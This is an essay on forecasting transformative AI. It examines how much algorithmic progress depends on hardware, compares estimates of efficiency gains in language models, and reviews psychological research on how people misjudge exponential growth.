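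This disagreement has since become less important than whether the two people were right to be persuaded by the thought experiment. Training GPT-3 took about 3×10²³ FLOP, and training Grok 4 took 3.2 OOMs more. If algorithms improved threefold a year over the five years between them, as Crox estimated, they added another 2.4 OOMs. Developers have therefore covered most of the first six OOMs of effective compute without producing TAI. Once they have covered all six, the person who spread her probability in proportion should give the next six a 71% chance of being enough, and the person who moved it all to 7–12 should give them 75%. Someone whom the thought experiment never persuaded would give them 38%.

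### If the software comes last

A missing idea could also change what happens after TAI arrives. In *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010), Shulman and Anders Sandberg, who was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered what follows if hardware becomes plentiful before anyone has the right software. Computers would keep improving in the meantime, so when somebody wrote the program, there would already be enough machines to run a great many copies.

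By the estimate given earlier, the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could run about 80 million human-equivalent workers if each worker needed 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the missing idea were found when the stock of chips was a hundred times as large, the chips' owners could run eight billion such workers, more than twice the human labour force, just by installing new software.

Transformative AI would spread more slowly if hardware were the last requirement to be met. Suppose the software existed today but each AI worker needed 10¹⁹ operations a second. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could run about 8,000 such workers. Their number would grow only as fast as factories could make chips, so governments and employers would have years to watch the change.

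In the software-limited case, the missing idea still sets the date, and extra hardware mainly makes the change that follows more abrupt. This is uncomfortable for anyone who finds the missing-ideas objection reassuring. The change may be less sudden, though, because the first version of a new program usually wastes a lot of computation. Companies also buy chips because AI earns money, so if present methods stopped improving for lack of an idea, purchases would slow and fewer chips would be available when someone found it.

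### LeCun, Marcus and ARC-AGI-3

The best-known proponents of this objection today are Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist. In *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, September 2026), LeCun calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has argued for years that machines need to learn how the physical world works, largely from video and other sensory data, and that predicting text won't teach them this. Marcus has long wanted to combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and some people declared that AGI had arrived, Marcus disagreed, according to *AGI has arrived* (Expansión, September 2026).

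Both therefore accept that TAI needs something current systems lack. The ARC Prize Foundation tests for this with problems designed so that systems can't solve them by recalling something similar. In its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, a player enters a game-like environment with no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Humans can solve every environment.

When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score by an AI system was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, according to *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize Foundation, July 2026). On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026).

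The gap between Astra's two scores comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it can remember. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9% with memory-management features that OpenAI designed. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test. A sceptical headline in The Next Web reads *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (September 2026), and the foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

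Even the lower score is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the objection. If language models and their descendants could only repeat patterns from their training, a rise from 0.5% to 62.7% within six months would be very surprising. Someone who had given that view a 50% chance, and who thinks such a rise is five times as likely if the view is false, should now give it about 17%.

A sceptic who thinks a different idea is missing has less reason to change her view. She may think that AI lacks the ability to learn a job over many months, or an understanding of physical objects, and short computer games test neither. She could add that developers knew the format of the test by March and had time to train for it. The difference between the harnesses also gives her some support, because better memory management is a software idea and it raised the score by 37 percentage points. But somebody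 had that idea and used it within six months of the test's release. The scores also don't show how much of the improvement came from computing power, so a forecaster can learn more from them about whether an idea is missing than about whether hardware will supply it.

Open-ended research is a harder test because no one has decided beforehand what the right answer looks like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on unpublished research questions prepared for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected the results in both cases. This is weak evidence, because there were only two cases and several newer models have overtaken Opus 4.8. Still, it fits what LeCun and Marcus would expect better than the ARC-AGI-3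 scores do, since the agents carried out the studies but produced no finding that specialists accepted.

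## How far software progress depends on hardware

The 69-year median wait for a missing idea assumed that the yearly chance of finding it stays at 1% whatever happens to hardware. If the chance instead starts at 1% and doubles with each tenfold increase in the compute available for experiments, and that compute grows by 0.7 OOM a year, the median wait falls to about seven years. The doubling is a made-up figure, but it shows how much weaker the argument becomes if better hardware helps people find better software.

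Hardware could help software progress in three ways: researchers can run more experiments, some methods are useful only at a large scale, and good results bring in money.

One argument that software progress depends on compute for experiments is that researchers discover most of what works by trying things. A commenter on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argued that if compute had never got cheaper, most clever algorithms of recent years would not exist. In the commenter's view, researchers would have spent their time on small hand-made adjustments of no lasting value and skipped the trial and error that published papers leave out. This is plausible, but nobody can check what would have happened.

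Some methods are of little use until models are large. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives two examples, training models to reason and training them on people's ratings of their answers. Both would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says that many other innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale, so developers need large training runs to find out which ideas to keep.

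Investment in AI pays for researchers as well as chips. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, noted that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and thought this was probably important for continued algorithmic progress. They also cited economists who found that doubling chip density every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If ideas in AI are getting harder to find in the same way, steady progress needs a growing research budget, which investors will provide only while the results impress them. Better hardware helps produce those results, but so do better algorithms, so hardware explains only part of the investment.

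### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Testing any of this requires a measure of algorithmic progress. Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, measured it against AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 set off the deep learning boom. Their version of AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of pictures in the ImageNet test. They trained later networks to the same accuracy and counted the FLOP each needed, multiplying the operations per picture by the number of pictures in one pass through the data and by the number of passes.

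EfficientNet, from 2019, matched AlexNet with 44 times less compute, because it needed 22 times fewer passes and half as many operations in each pass. Over seven years, the compute needed therefore halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold improvement in hardware over the same period.

Small training choices affect the measured efficiency gain. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping there would have reduced the measured gain to 30-fold. Smoothing the learning-rate schedule often raised the measured efficiency of newer designs by a factor of two to four. The rate of improvement also varied between tasks. In machine translation, the compute needed to match an earlier system fell 61-fold in three years.

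The nine-month halving time given earlier comes from Erdil and Besiroglu's later statistical estimate for image recognition. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* reports that estimate as 0.4 OOM a year, with an 80% range of 0.24 to 0.78. Hernandez and Brown's figure is about 0.23 OOM a year, just below that range.

Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the performance target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an old design might need anywhere from a little more compute to an enormous amount, depending on how hard the target is, so better algorithms can appear to have contributed very little or nearly everything. Hernandez and Brown knew that their count left out the progress that had made AlexNet's own result possible. They guessed that an earlier game-playing program, if scaled up, could have needed 1,000 times as much compute to reach AlphaGo's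 level at Go, so they thought 44-fold might greatly understate the progress in image recognition.

### Old and new chess programs

Chess shows the same problem clearly, because people can run old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's dialogue, one participant compared Fritz, which won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, a much later program. He avoided the newest programs because they contain neural networks, and the compute used to train them would have confused the comparison.

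With the modern program, somebody could have won the 1995 championship using about 50 times less compute than the winner. With modern hardware, they could have spent well over 1,000 times less on computing. Hardware therefore looks far more important than software for winning in 1995. For playing as well as programs did in 2015, software looks more important, because a fixed program gains less and less from each increase in compute, and old programs practically can't reach the modern standard.

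It may help to see this with invented chess ratings.

| | 1995 machine | 2015 machine |
|---|---|---|
| **1995 program** | 2,400 | 2,800 |
| **2015 program** | 2,700 | 3,400 |

Replacing both the machine and the program adds 1,000 points. If we replace the machine first, it adds 400 points and the new program then adds 600, so hardware's share is 40%. If we replace the program first, it adds 300 points and the new machine then adds 700, so hardware's share is 70%. The shares differ because the new machine adds 300 more points when it runs the new program than when it runs the old one. Those 300 points come from having both, so neither order is more correct.

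Hernandez and Brown cite a 2013 review by Katja Grace, which found that in chess, Go and several other fields, algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as hardware. For chess and Go, she estimated how many rating points a doubling of hardware was worth and credited software with the rest. Applied to the figures in the table, that method credits software with 600 points if the value of a doubling is measured on the old program, but only 300 if it is measured on the new one. This dependence on the choice of program is also a reason for caution about the earlier estimate that two-thirds of the improvement in language models came from larger scale.

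### Estimates for language models

For language models, several studies have found that the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. According to Epoch AI, the best known is a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, whose 95% range is 1.5 to 64 after an update with newer data. A 2025 study by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also estimated a threefold fall, with a range of 2 to 40. The 2024 study assumed that all companies have equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could have made the estimate much too high or much too low.

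Another difficulty is that models soon get nearly everything right on any one test, which leaves few tests that cover many years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score per model. This is also the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

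where k is how much capability extra compute brings and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

Estimating k requires families of models that differ only in scale. Three families had enough data, each a generation of Meta's Llama. Their average k was 0.168, while b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

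Across the three families, the estimates ranged from 1 to 50, mostly because of k. The estimate is about 4 with Llama 2 alone and about 20 with Llama 3.1, whose larger versions gained less from their extra compute. If compute brings less capability, better software has to explain more of the improvement. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 behaves differently, and they trust its estimate less.

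This uncertainty has a large effect on dates. The 5.3-OOM gap between Grok 4 and the central requirement in Epoch AI's compute-based framework, which takes 7.6 years to close with no algorithmic progress, takes 3.6 years at sixfold a year and 2.2 years at 50-fold. (Too low a rate may also have made Cotra's median more than a decade too late.)

The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which uses models released between 2023 and 2025. Its author, Aaron Scher, chose a series of scores on an index of ten tests. For each score, he listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to estimate how fast the compute needed had fallen. The median across the scores was 16-fold a year, and an average he weighted by judgement was about 60-fold.

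The lines for single scores ranged from about twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, and some rested on only two or three models. A critic commenting on the full post took this as a sign that the method was unreliable. He first blamed two models that had used a great deal of compute for what they could do, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Scher removed both, which lowered the weighted average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew that objection. He still thought the figures were too high, because developers increasingly train models for the tests and because training figures leave out the compute that newer models spend on reasoning. Scher's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200, which was close to the fall of about 13-fold implied by the critic's prediction for one score.

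### Catching up and moving ahead

MIRI's estimate is for catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers find ways to match an existing model's performance with less compute. Frontier progress is the extent to which better algorithms raise the best performance achievable with a given amount of compute. It is harder to measure because that requires knowing how well the methods of, say, 2020 would perform with today's compute, and nobody has trained such a model.

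Catching up to an existing model is often easier than building a better one, partly because a developer can use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT with about 3% of the training compute, but BERT had to be trained first. Distillation doesn't help the developer of the world's best model build a better one with the same compute, because there is no stronger model to copy. Part of catch-up progress is therefore a delayed benefit of large training runs, and would slow if those runs stopped growing.

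Nobody has built transformative AI yet, so forecasting the date of the first system requires the frontier rate. Using 60-fold a year instead of threefold shortens the time to close the 5.3-OOM gap from 4.5 years to 2.1. The catch-up rate helps estimate how soon others could follow. At 16-fold a year, they could match the first system two years later with 1/256 of the compute.

### Gains that grow with scale

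Ho's 2024 study implied that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the gains to particular inventions. They removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch to a new basic design, gives 21.7-fold, but testing them all together showed a gain of only 7.9-fold.

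That new design was the Transformer, which lets a model use all the earlier words in a text directly. It replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes one word at a time and carries forward a summary. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

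A new design's advantage over an old one grows with compute when the new design's performance improves faster as compute increases. Suppose the loss above its minimum falls in proportion to C^(−α) for the old design and C^(−β) for the new one, where C is training compute. To match what the new design does with C, the old design needs compute proportional to C^(β/α). The new design's advantage, measured as the ratio of the old design's compute to the new one's, is therefore proportional to C^(β/α − 1). If β is 20% larger than α, each tenfold increase in compute raises the advantage by 58%, and six such increases raise it about 16-fold, even if nobody invents anything new in the meantime.

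Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their trend lines to 1.3×10²² FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023, and credited the Transformer with a 352-fold efficiency gain at that scale. The "Chinchilla" correction of 2022, which changed how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data, contributed another 3.7-fold. The remaining improvements contributed 2.6-fold, and together the gains multiply to about 3,360-fold. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, whose value grows with compute, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At only 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms might yield about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law provides over the same period.

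The measured rate also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Mixture of experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, are about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers at any size, but their advantage over an LSTM increases by about 63% a year as the models grow. A forecaster who extends the 63% trend is assuming that compute will keep growing, even if she thinks she is forecasting only software.

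These results come from very small experiments. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the lines extend five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Epoch AI also reports that an earlier version of the work gave a total gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP, which shows how sensitive the figure is. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. But the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when the difference in slopes was changed by 25% either way, so that result seems more trustworthy than the exact figure of 88%.

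### What counts as algorithmic progress

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) used these results to argue that the label "algorithmic progress" covers several different things. Byrnes, who says he is no expert on training language models, separates improvements to the learning method from techniques for handling long texts, adjustments to particular hardware, better data, and changes that a single efficiency figure can't measure, such as reasoning. He thinks better learning methods, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have probably given less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year.

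Adjustments to hardware can improve efficiency a lot, but they have a ceiling, because a chip can't work more than 100% of the time. They are also easy to count twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity. It buys more chips, utilization falls to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. If the company calls this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, and a forecaster multiplies it by the growth in the number of chips, the forecaster has counted the same improvement twice. Byrnes suspects that something like this explains why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates algorithmic gains of about fourfold a year. That rate would compound to 16,000-fold over seven years, which Byrnes finds unbelievable.

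As a check, he looked at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. He suggests that this roughly 600-fold fall could be the product of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from adjustments to hardware and 8-fold from better data. He chose these guesses to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

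Several other people also think data accounts for much of software progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge compares Llama 2, which was trained mostly on random web pages, with the newer Qwen3, which was trained on vast amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and quiz questions. Llama 2 may well be better at recalling things like obscure forum posts, which nobody tests.

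Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea directly. They trained small models with different combinations of model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Changing both together reduced it about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. As with the chess programs, the separate gains don't combine simply; multiplying them would give 44-fold.

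Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design mattered less. Much of that work aimed to make large training runs possible, for example by keeping the calculations stable and the memory from running out, and a small experiment can't measure that benefit. Small experiments may, however, overstate the value of data selection. A small model has limited capacity and needs carefully chosen text, whereas a large one can also learn from lower-quality material, so careful selection might bring smaller gains at the scale of the leading models.

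Progress from data depends less on ever-larger training runs, but it still needs some hardware because developers have to run models to generate artificial text. Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely explanation for recent progress, since capabilities kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little.

### Research effort in place of compute

If growth in compute slows, companies could hire more researchers or, eventually, use AI systems to do the research. How much that would help depends on how well research effort can substitute for compute. Suppose research output is the square root of the product of research effort and experimental compute. A hundredfold increase in effort would then raise output tenfold with no extra compute. But if every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, and all of it is already in use, the same increase would not raise output.

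Data work looks fairly promising for replacing compute with effort, because researchers can test many ways of selecting text on small models. The compute that trained Grok 4 could run 50 million experiments of the largest size that Patel and Han ran. Finding the Chinchilla correction, by contrast, took a series of very large training runs, and according to Byrnes the mistake it fixed made little difference until models were big. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might even make small models worse and large ones better, in which case small experiments would lead researchers to reject them.

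Economic models of automated AI research usually express this through the returns to research, r. Doubling the total research effort to date multiplies software efficiency by 2^r, so efficiency also doubles when r = 1. Once AI does the research, more efficient software also means more or better researchers, so each doubling can come faster than the last if r is above 1. If r is below 1, progress gradually slows. Epoch AI reports that published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

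Some of the gains that those estimates attribute to research may have come from compute. Suppose software efficiency has risen by 0.48 OOM (threefold) a year while cumulative research effort has doubled every year, a rise of 0.3 OOM. Then r is 1.6, and automated research would speed itself up. If half of the efficiency gain came from training larger models, r is only 0.8, which is too low for that. But if efficiency has risen tenfold a year, r is still about 1.7 after halving the gain. Nobody has measured the rate of efficiency growth or the share due to larger models well enough to tell which case is right.

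Forecasts for fully automated research differ accordingly. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median of about 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute from software in the first year. Epoch AI's essay gives about a 15% chance of something like 5 orders of magnitude in a year, because its author expects a shortage of compute to hold the research back. Both figures are personal judgements.

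### When hardware growth changes

The table shows how dependence on hardware would change the wait for four more OOMs of effective compute. Training compute has been growing by 0.7 OOM a year, and algorithms have been improving threefold a year. The part of algorithmic progress that depends on compute speeds up or slows down in proportion to compute growth, and the rest continues as before.

| Share of algorithmic progress that depends on compute growth | Wait if compute growth falls to 0.2 OOM a year | Wait if it stays at 0.7 | Wait if it rises to 1.0 |
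|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 years | 3.4 years | 2.7 years |
| Half | 7.9 years | 3.4 years | 2.5 years |
| 88% | 10.6 years | 3.4 years | 2.4 years |

Evidence of slower hardware progress should therefore change a forecast much more if software progress depends on hardware. Evidence of faster hardware progress matters about equally either way, because compute would then grow so fast that software would add relatively little. The bottom row is probably too pessimistic about a slowdown, because some of the Transformer's advantage appeared even in small models, and Gundlach and colleagues didn't test the effect of data experimentally.

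If research effort can easily replace compute, a company facing a chip shortage could make up part of the loss by putting more people or AI agents to work on algorithms. In that case, the forecaster's response to a slowdown should be closer to the one in the top row. If effort can't replace compute, the slowdown also delays any speed-up from automated research. She should look at the companies' total computing power as well as their largest training runs, because a company that stops enlarging its biggest model might use the spare chips for experiments.

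The same reasoning applies to someone who thinks an essential idea is missing. The example with a median wait of seven years assumed that each tenfold increase in experimental compute doubles the chance of finding the idea. If growth in that compute falls from 0.7 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year after four years, the median wait rises to about nine and a half years. For a sceptic who thinks experiments make no difference to finding the idea, the median wait stays at 69 years.

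## How people extrapolate exponential growth

All of these waits come from compounding a growth rate over several years. People who do this by intuition usually underestimate the total growth by a lot, an error psychologists call exponential growth bias. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* quotes the economists Stango and Zinman, who define it as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". Linearizing means treating a quantity that multiplies by a constant factor as if it grew by a constant amount.

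A forecaster with this bias would underestimate future compute and might therefore predict TAI too late. The laboratory studies used invented number series, epidemics, savings accounts and sales charts, and none tested AI forecasts.

### The 1975 experiment

In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people five yearly values of a fast-growing quantity and asked for an intuitive estimate of its value five years later. One such series was 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so at the same growth rate the value five years later would be about 22,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of participants gave less than half the correct answer and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

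A simple model fits the answers well. If the quantity really grows by a factor of e^b a year (e is about 2.718), people behave as if it grew by

α × e^(βb),

where β is the share of the exponent they take into account and α is a general willingness to give large numbers. According to Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, β was about 0.20 for most people who saw numbers and 0.04 for most who saw graphs. With α at 1, somebody who uses 20% of the exponent thinks the series above grows 1.22-fold a year and predicts 403 instead of 22,000. The same mistake with training compute, which grows fivefold a year, would turn five years of growth from a factor of 3,125 into a factor of 5.

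### Problems with the design

The 90% figure overstates how badly people extrapolate. Because the series grows quickly and the answer is many steps away, a small misjudgement of the growth factor produces a large error. Someone who thinks the numbers grow 2.35-fold a year rather than 2.72-fold will give an estimate below half the correct value. They would have to think the factor is about 1.7 or less to give an estimate below a tenth of it, so the two-thirds figure is better evidence of a real bias.

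The scoring also assumes there is only one correct way to continue the series, but many curves pass through the same five numbers. Gregory Jones, a psychologist at Bristol, proposed that people fit a polynomial, a curve built from powers such as x² and x³. The simplest polynomial through 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 reaches 2,625 after four more years, while the exponential reaches 8,100. A participant who followed the polynomial would match all the data and still count as badly biased. In *Perception of inflation* (1984), Jones argued that this kind of model described people's answers to a later experiment better than a misjudged exponent did.

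Wagenaar and Timmers tested Jones's idea in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. They showed 128 psychology students three, five or seven numbers from the same stretch of exponential growth. If people fit the simplest polynomial, more numbers should lead to higher answers, because the polynomial then follows the exponential more closely. But the answers went down, and students who saw three numbers gave estimates about three times as high as those who saw seven. Wagenaar and Timmers think people look at the differences between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when more numbers cover the same stretch. Students who saw fewer numbers gave larger answers whatever the growth rate was, but they were no more sensitive to the rate.

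Another problem is that a low answer might mean someone misunderstands exponential growth, or only that they can't do the multiplication. Few people can multiply 148 by 2.7 five times in their heads, and the students in the later experiment had 20 seconds for each question.

These objections make the original percentages less reliable, but the bias also appears in experiments that avoid some of these problems. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed the number of known coronavirus cases on each of five days in March 2020 that had just passed, so they didn't have to extrapolate. Their average guesses formed almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Some participants may have remembered old news, which would produce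 a similar error.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, told participants how fast a quantity grew, which left no ambiguity about which curve to continue. The participants were 227 students at Swiss universities, none of them in mathematics, science or engineering. Each read about a country with 974 cases of a disease and estimated, without a calculator, how many cases there would be after 30 days. One group saw the growth as a daily percentage, and the other saw the same growth as a doubling time.

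| Growth | Correct answer | Median answer, given the percentage | Median answer, given the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day, or doubling every 8 days | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 26% a day, or doubling every 3 days | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |

With the faster growth, 90% of the percentage group and 67% of the doubling-time group gave answers that were too low. Doubling times probably help because they turn the problem into counting. Something that doubles every three days doubles ten times in thirty days, so it grows by a factor of 1,024. Similarly, someone who knows that training compute doubles every 5.2 months can work out that it grows about a thousandfold in four years and four months, which is much harder to see from "fivefold a year".

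The estimated bias in the median answer of 15,000 depends on the model. In Wagenaar and Sagaria's model with α at 1, that answer corresponds to using 39% of the exponent, and the doubling-time group's answer corresponds to 80%. Levy and Tasoff's model treats people's beliefs as a weighted average of linear and exponential growth. Linear growth, which adds 26% of the original 974 cases every day, gives about 8,600 after 30 days, so an answer of 15,000 puts less than 1% of the weight on exponential growth. It would therefore be a mistake to correct somebody's forecast with a number such as 20% or 39% from one of these studies.

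Schonger and Sele also asked how many infections the country would avoid if it slowed growth from 26% to 9% a day. The correct answer is about 985,000. Both groups vastly underestimated it, by more than one would expect from their answers to the two separate growth questions. Questions about a slowdown in compute have the same form. If training compute grew only as fast as price-performance, it would grow about 7-fold in five years instead of 3,125-fold. Someone judging by intuition may greatly underestimate the effect of such a slowdown.

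*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* uses the same scenario but expresses the slowdown as a delay, calculating that slower growth would postpone the millionth case by about 50 days. Fifty days is easier to grasp than 985,000 infections, and AI timelines also estimate how long something will take. Errors in the growth rate also affect estimates of time less. If a forecaster uses only half the true exponent, her estimate of compute ten years from now can be wrong by several orders of magnitude, but her estimate of the wait for a given level of compute is wrong by a factor of two.

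### Confidence and calculators

The Swiss students knew about the bias, but this evidently didn't protect them from it. When asked how most of the other participants had answered the question about faster growth, 83% of the percentage group and 91% of the doubling-time group said too low or far too low.

Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, measured how well people judge their own accuracy. They analysed answers from 76 business students to 14 questions about savings and investments. The students had learned about compound interest the year before. When they answered without a calculator, they gave themselves an average 37% chance of being within 10% of the correct answer, but only 7.9% of their answers were that close. The experimenters paid them for accurate answers and for accurate statements of confidence, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain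 the gap.

The students then answered the same questions with a pocket calculator, which separated poor arithmetic from poor understanding. The share of answers within 10% of the correct value rose to 75%. On the simplest questions, such as the future value of one investment, it reached 89%. On the hardest, which combined several payments that had grown for different lengths of time, it was still only 10%, although the students' average confidence was 59%.

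Participants also misjudged when the calculator would help. On the hardest questions, it would have raised their earnings by about €1.60, but they were willing to pay €8.65 for it, roughly what they offered on the easy questions.

A compute model multiplies correctly, so it removes the mistake that Wagenaar and Sagaria measured, as the calculator did for these students. A forecaster using one can still combine the wrong quantities, or count one of them, such as longer training runs, twice. Cordes and colleagues' results suggest that she should be most suspicious of her confidence when the model has many interacting parts.

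### Graphs and logarithmic axes

Many people see compute trends as charts rather than numbers. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extrapolate scatterplots by pointing to a place on the graph or giving a number. They varied whether the trend was linear or exponential, whether the vertical axis was linear or logarithmic, and how widely the points scattered around the trend.

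People extrapolated linear trends precisely and with little bias, but they consistently underestimated noisy exponential trends, whether they answered by pointing or by giving a number. Ciccione and colleagues could explain the errors by assuming that people sometimes mistake a noisy exponential for a quadratic, a curve that grows with the square of time. Jones had earlier proposed a similar explanation. For example, a quadratic through 3, 20 and 148 reaches only 737 at the point where the exponential reaches 8,100.

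The bias was smaller when people knew more mathematics, saw a smooth curve instead of scattered points, or saw a logarithmic axis. The axis probably helps because it turns exponential growth into a straight line, which people extend well. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, a study of 122 people during the coronavirus pandemic, participants also underestimated growth most on linear axes, especially when the epidemic was far advanced.

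Logarithmic axes cause other mistakes. In the experiment in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, logarithmic axes helped people predict future growth but made it harder to read values off the chart, because people treated the small marks between the labels as evenly spaced. On a chart of training compute, the point halfway between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP is about 3×10²⁵, not 5.5×10²⁵. When asked to estimate growth, participants with a linear axis underestimated it and those with a logarithmic axis overestimated it. Nearly every chart of compute has a logarithmic axis, so its readers may not underestimate growth at all, and some may overestimate it.

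Inverting the quantity, so that it falls instead of rising, also helps people extrapolate. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students at Utrecht falling series, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, whose correct value five years later is 3. The typical student now used more than half of the exponent, and the best quarter were about right. A reader should therefore find it easier to judge the falling price of a fixed calculation than the rising amount of calculation a dollar buys. At the recent rate of improvement, a calculation that costs $100 today would cost about $14 in five years.

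Some of the students had to estimate when a falling series would reach a stated level, the task in these experiments most like forecasting a timeline. They did well, and even relatively poor performers were off by at most about two years. But the correct answer to all 21 questions was 1980, a round number five years after the last value. Someone who guessed "about five years" every time would have scored well without noticing the growth rate.

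### Trend damping

People also tend to expect trends to weaken. Trend damping means forecasting a smaller change than the trend would produce if it continued. In a single answer, it can look the same as exponential growth bias, which is misjudging where the curve leads. But the cause may be different, because someone who damps a trend may know where the curve leads and doubt that the trend will continue unchanged.

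*Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013) asked whether people are making an error when they forecast less change than a trend implies. The usual explanation was that people start from the last value they see and don't adjust far enough from it. Another was that the experiments produced the effect, because participants who see many series shift their forecasts towards the average series. Harvey and Reimers suggested that people have learned from experience how trends usually behave.

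In their first experiment, Harvey and Reimers analysed forecasts from 662 people, each of whom saw 20 charts of a company's past sales and predicted the next eight values. Forecasts for steep curves were too low, as expected, but forecasts for the flattest curves were too high. People can't merely have been adjusting too little from the last value, because then they would never overshoot a rising trend. Both errors grew when the data were noisier. People also gave lower forecasts for the same curve when the other charts they saw were flatter. A second experiment, which used straight lines and paid participants for accuracy, had similar results.

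Participants might have damped trends only because the other charts influenced them, so a third experiment showed each person a single series. Their forecasts were still too low for steep trends and, to a lesser degree, too high for flat ones. They must therefore have formed their expectations before the experiment.

Those expectations are often sensible, because growth in the real world tends to run out of resources. The standard description is logistic growth, in which a quantity y has a growth rate of

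r × (1 − y/K),

where r is the initial rate and K is a ceiling. While y is far below K, the curve is practically exponential. At a tenth of the ceiling it is still only 10% below the exponential it started on, and even at half the ceiling it has fallen short by just a factor of two. That is 0.3 OOM, which is hard to see on a chart that covers a dozen. If training compute were growing fivefold a year towards a fixed ceiling, it would go from 1% of the ceiling to half of it in under three years. A chart can therefore look straight until shortly before the growth ends.

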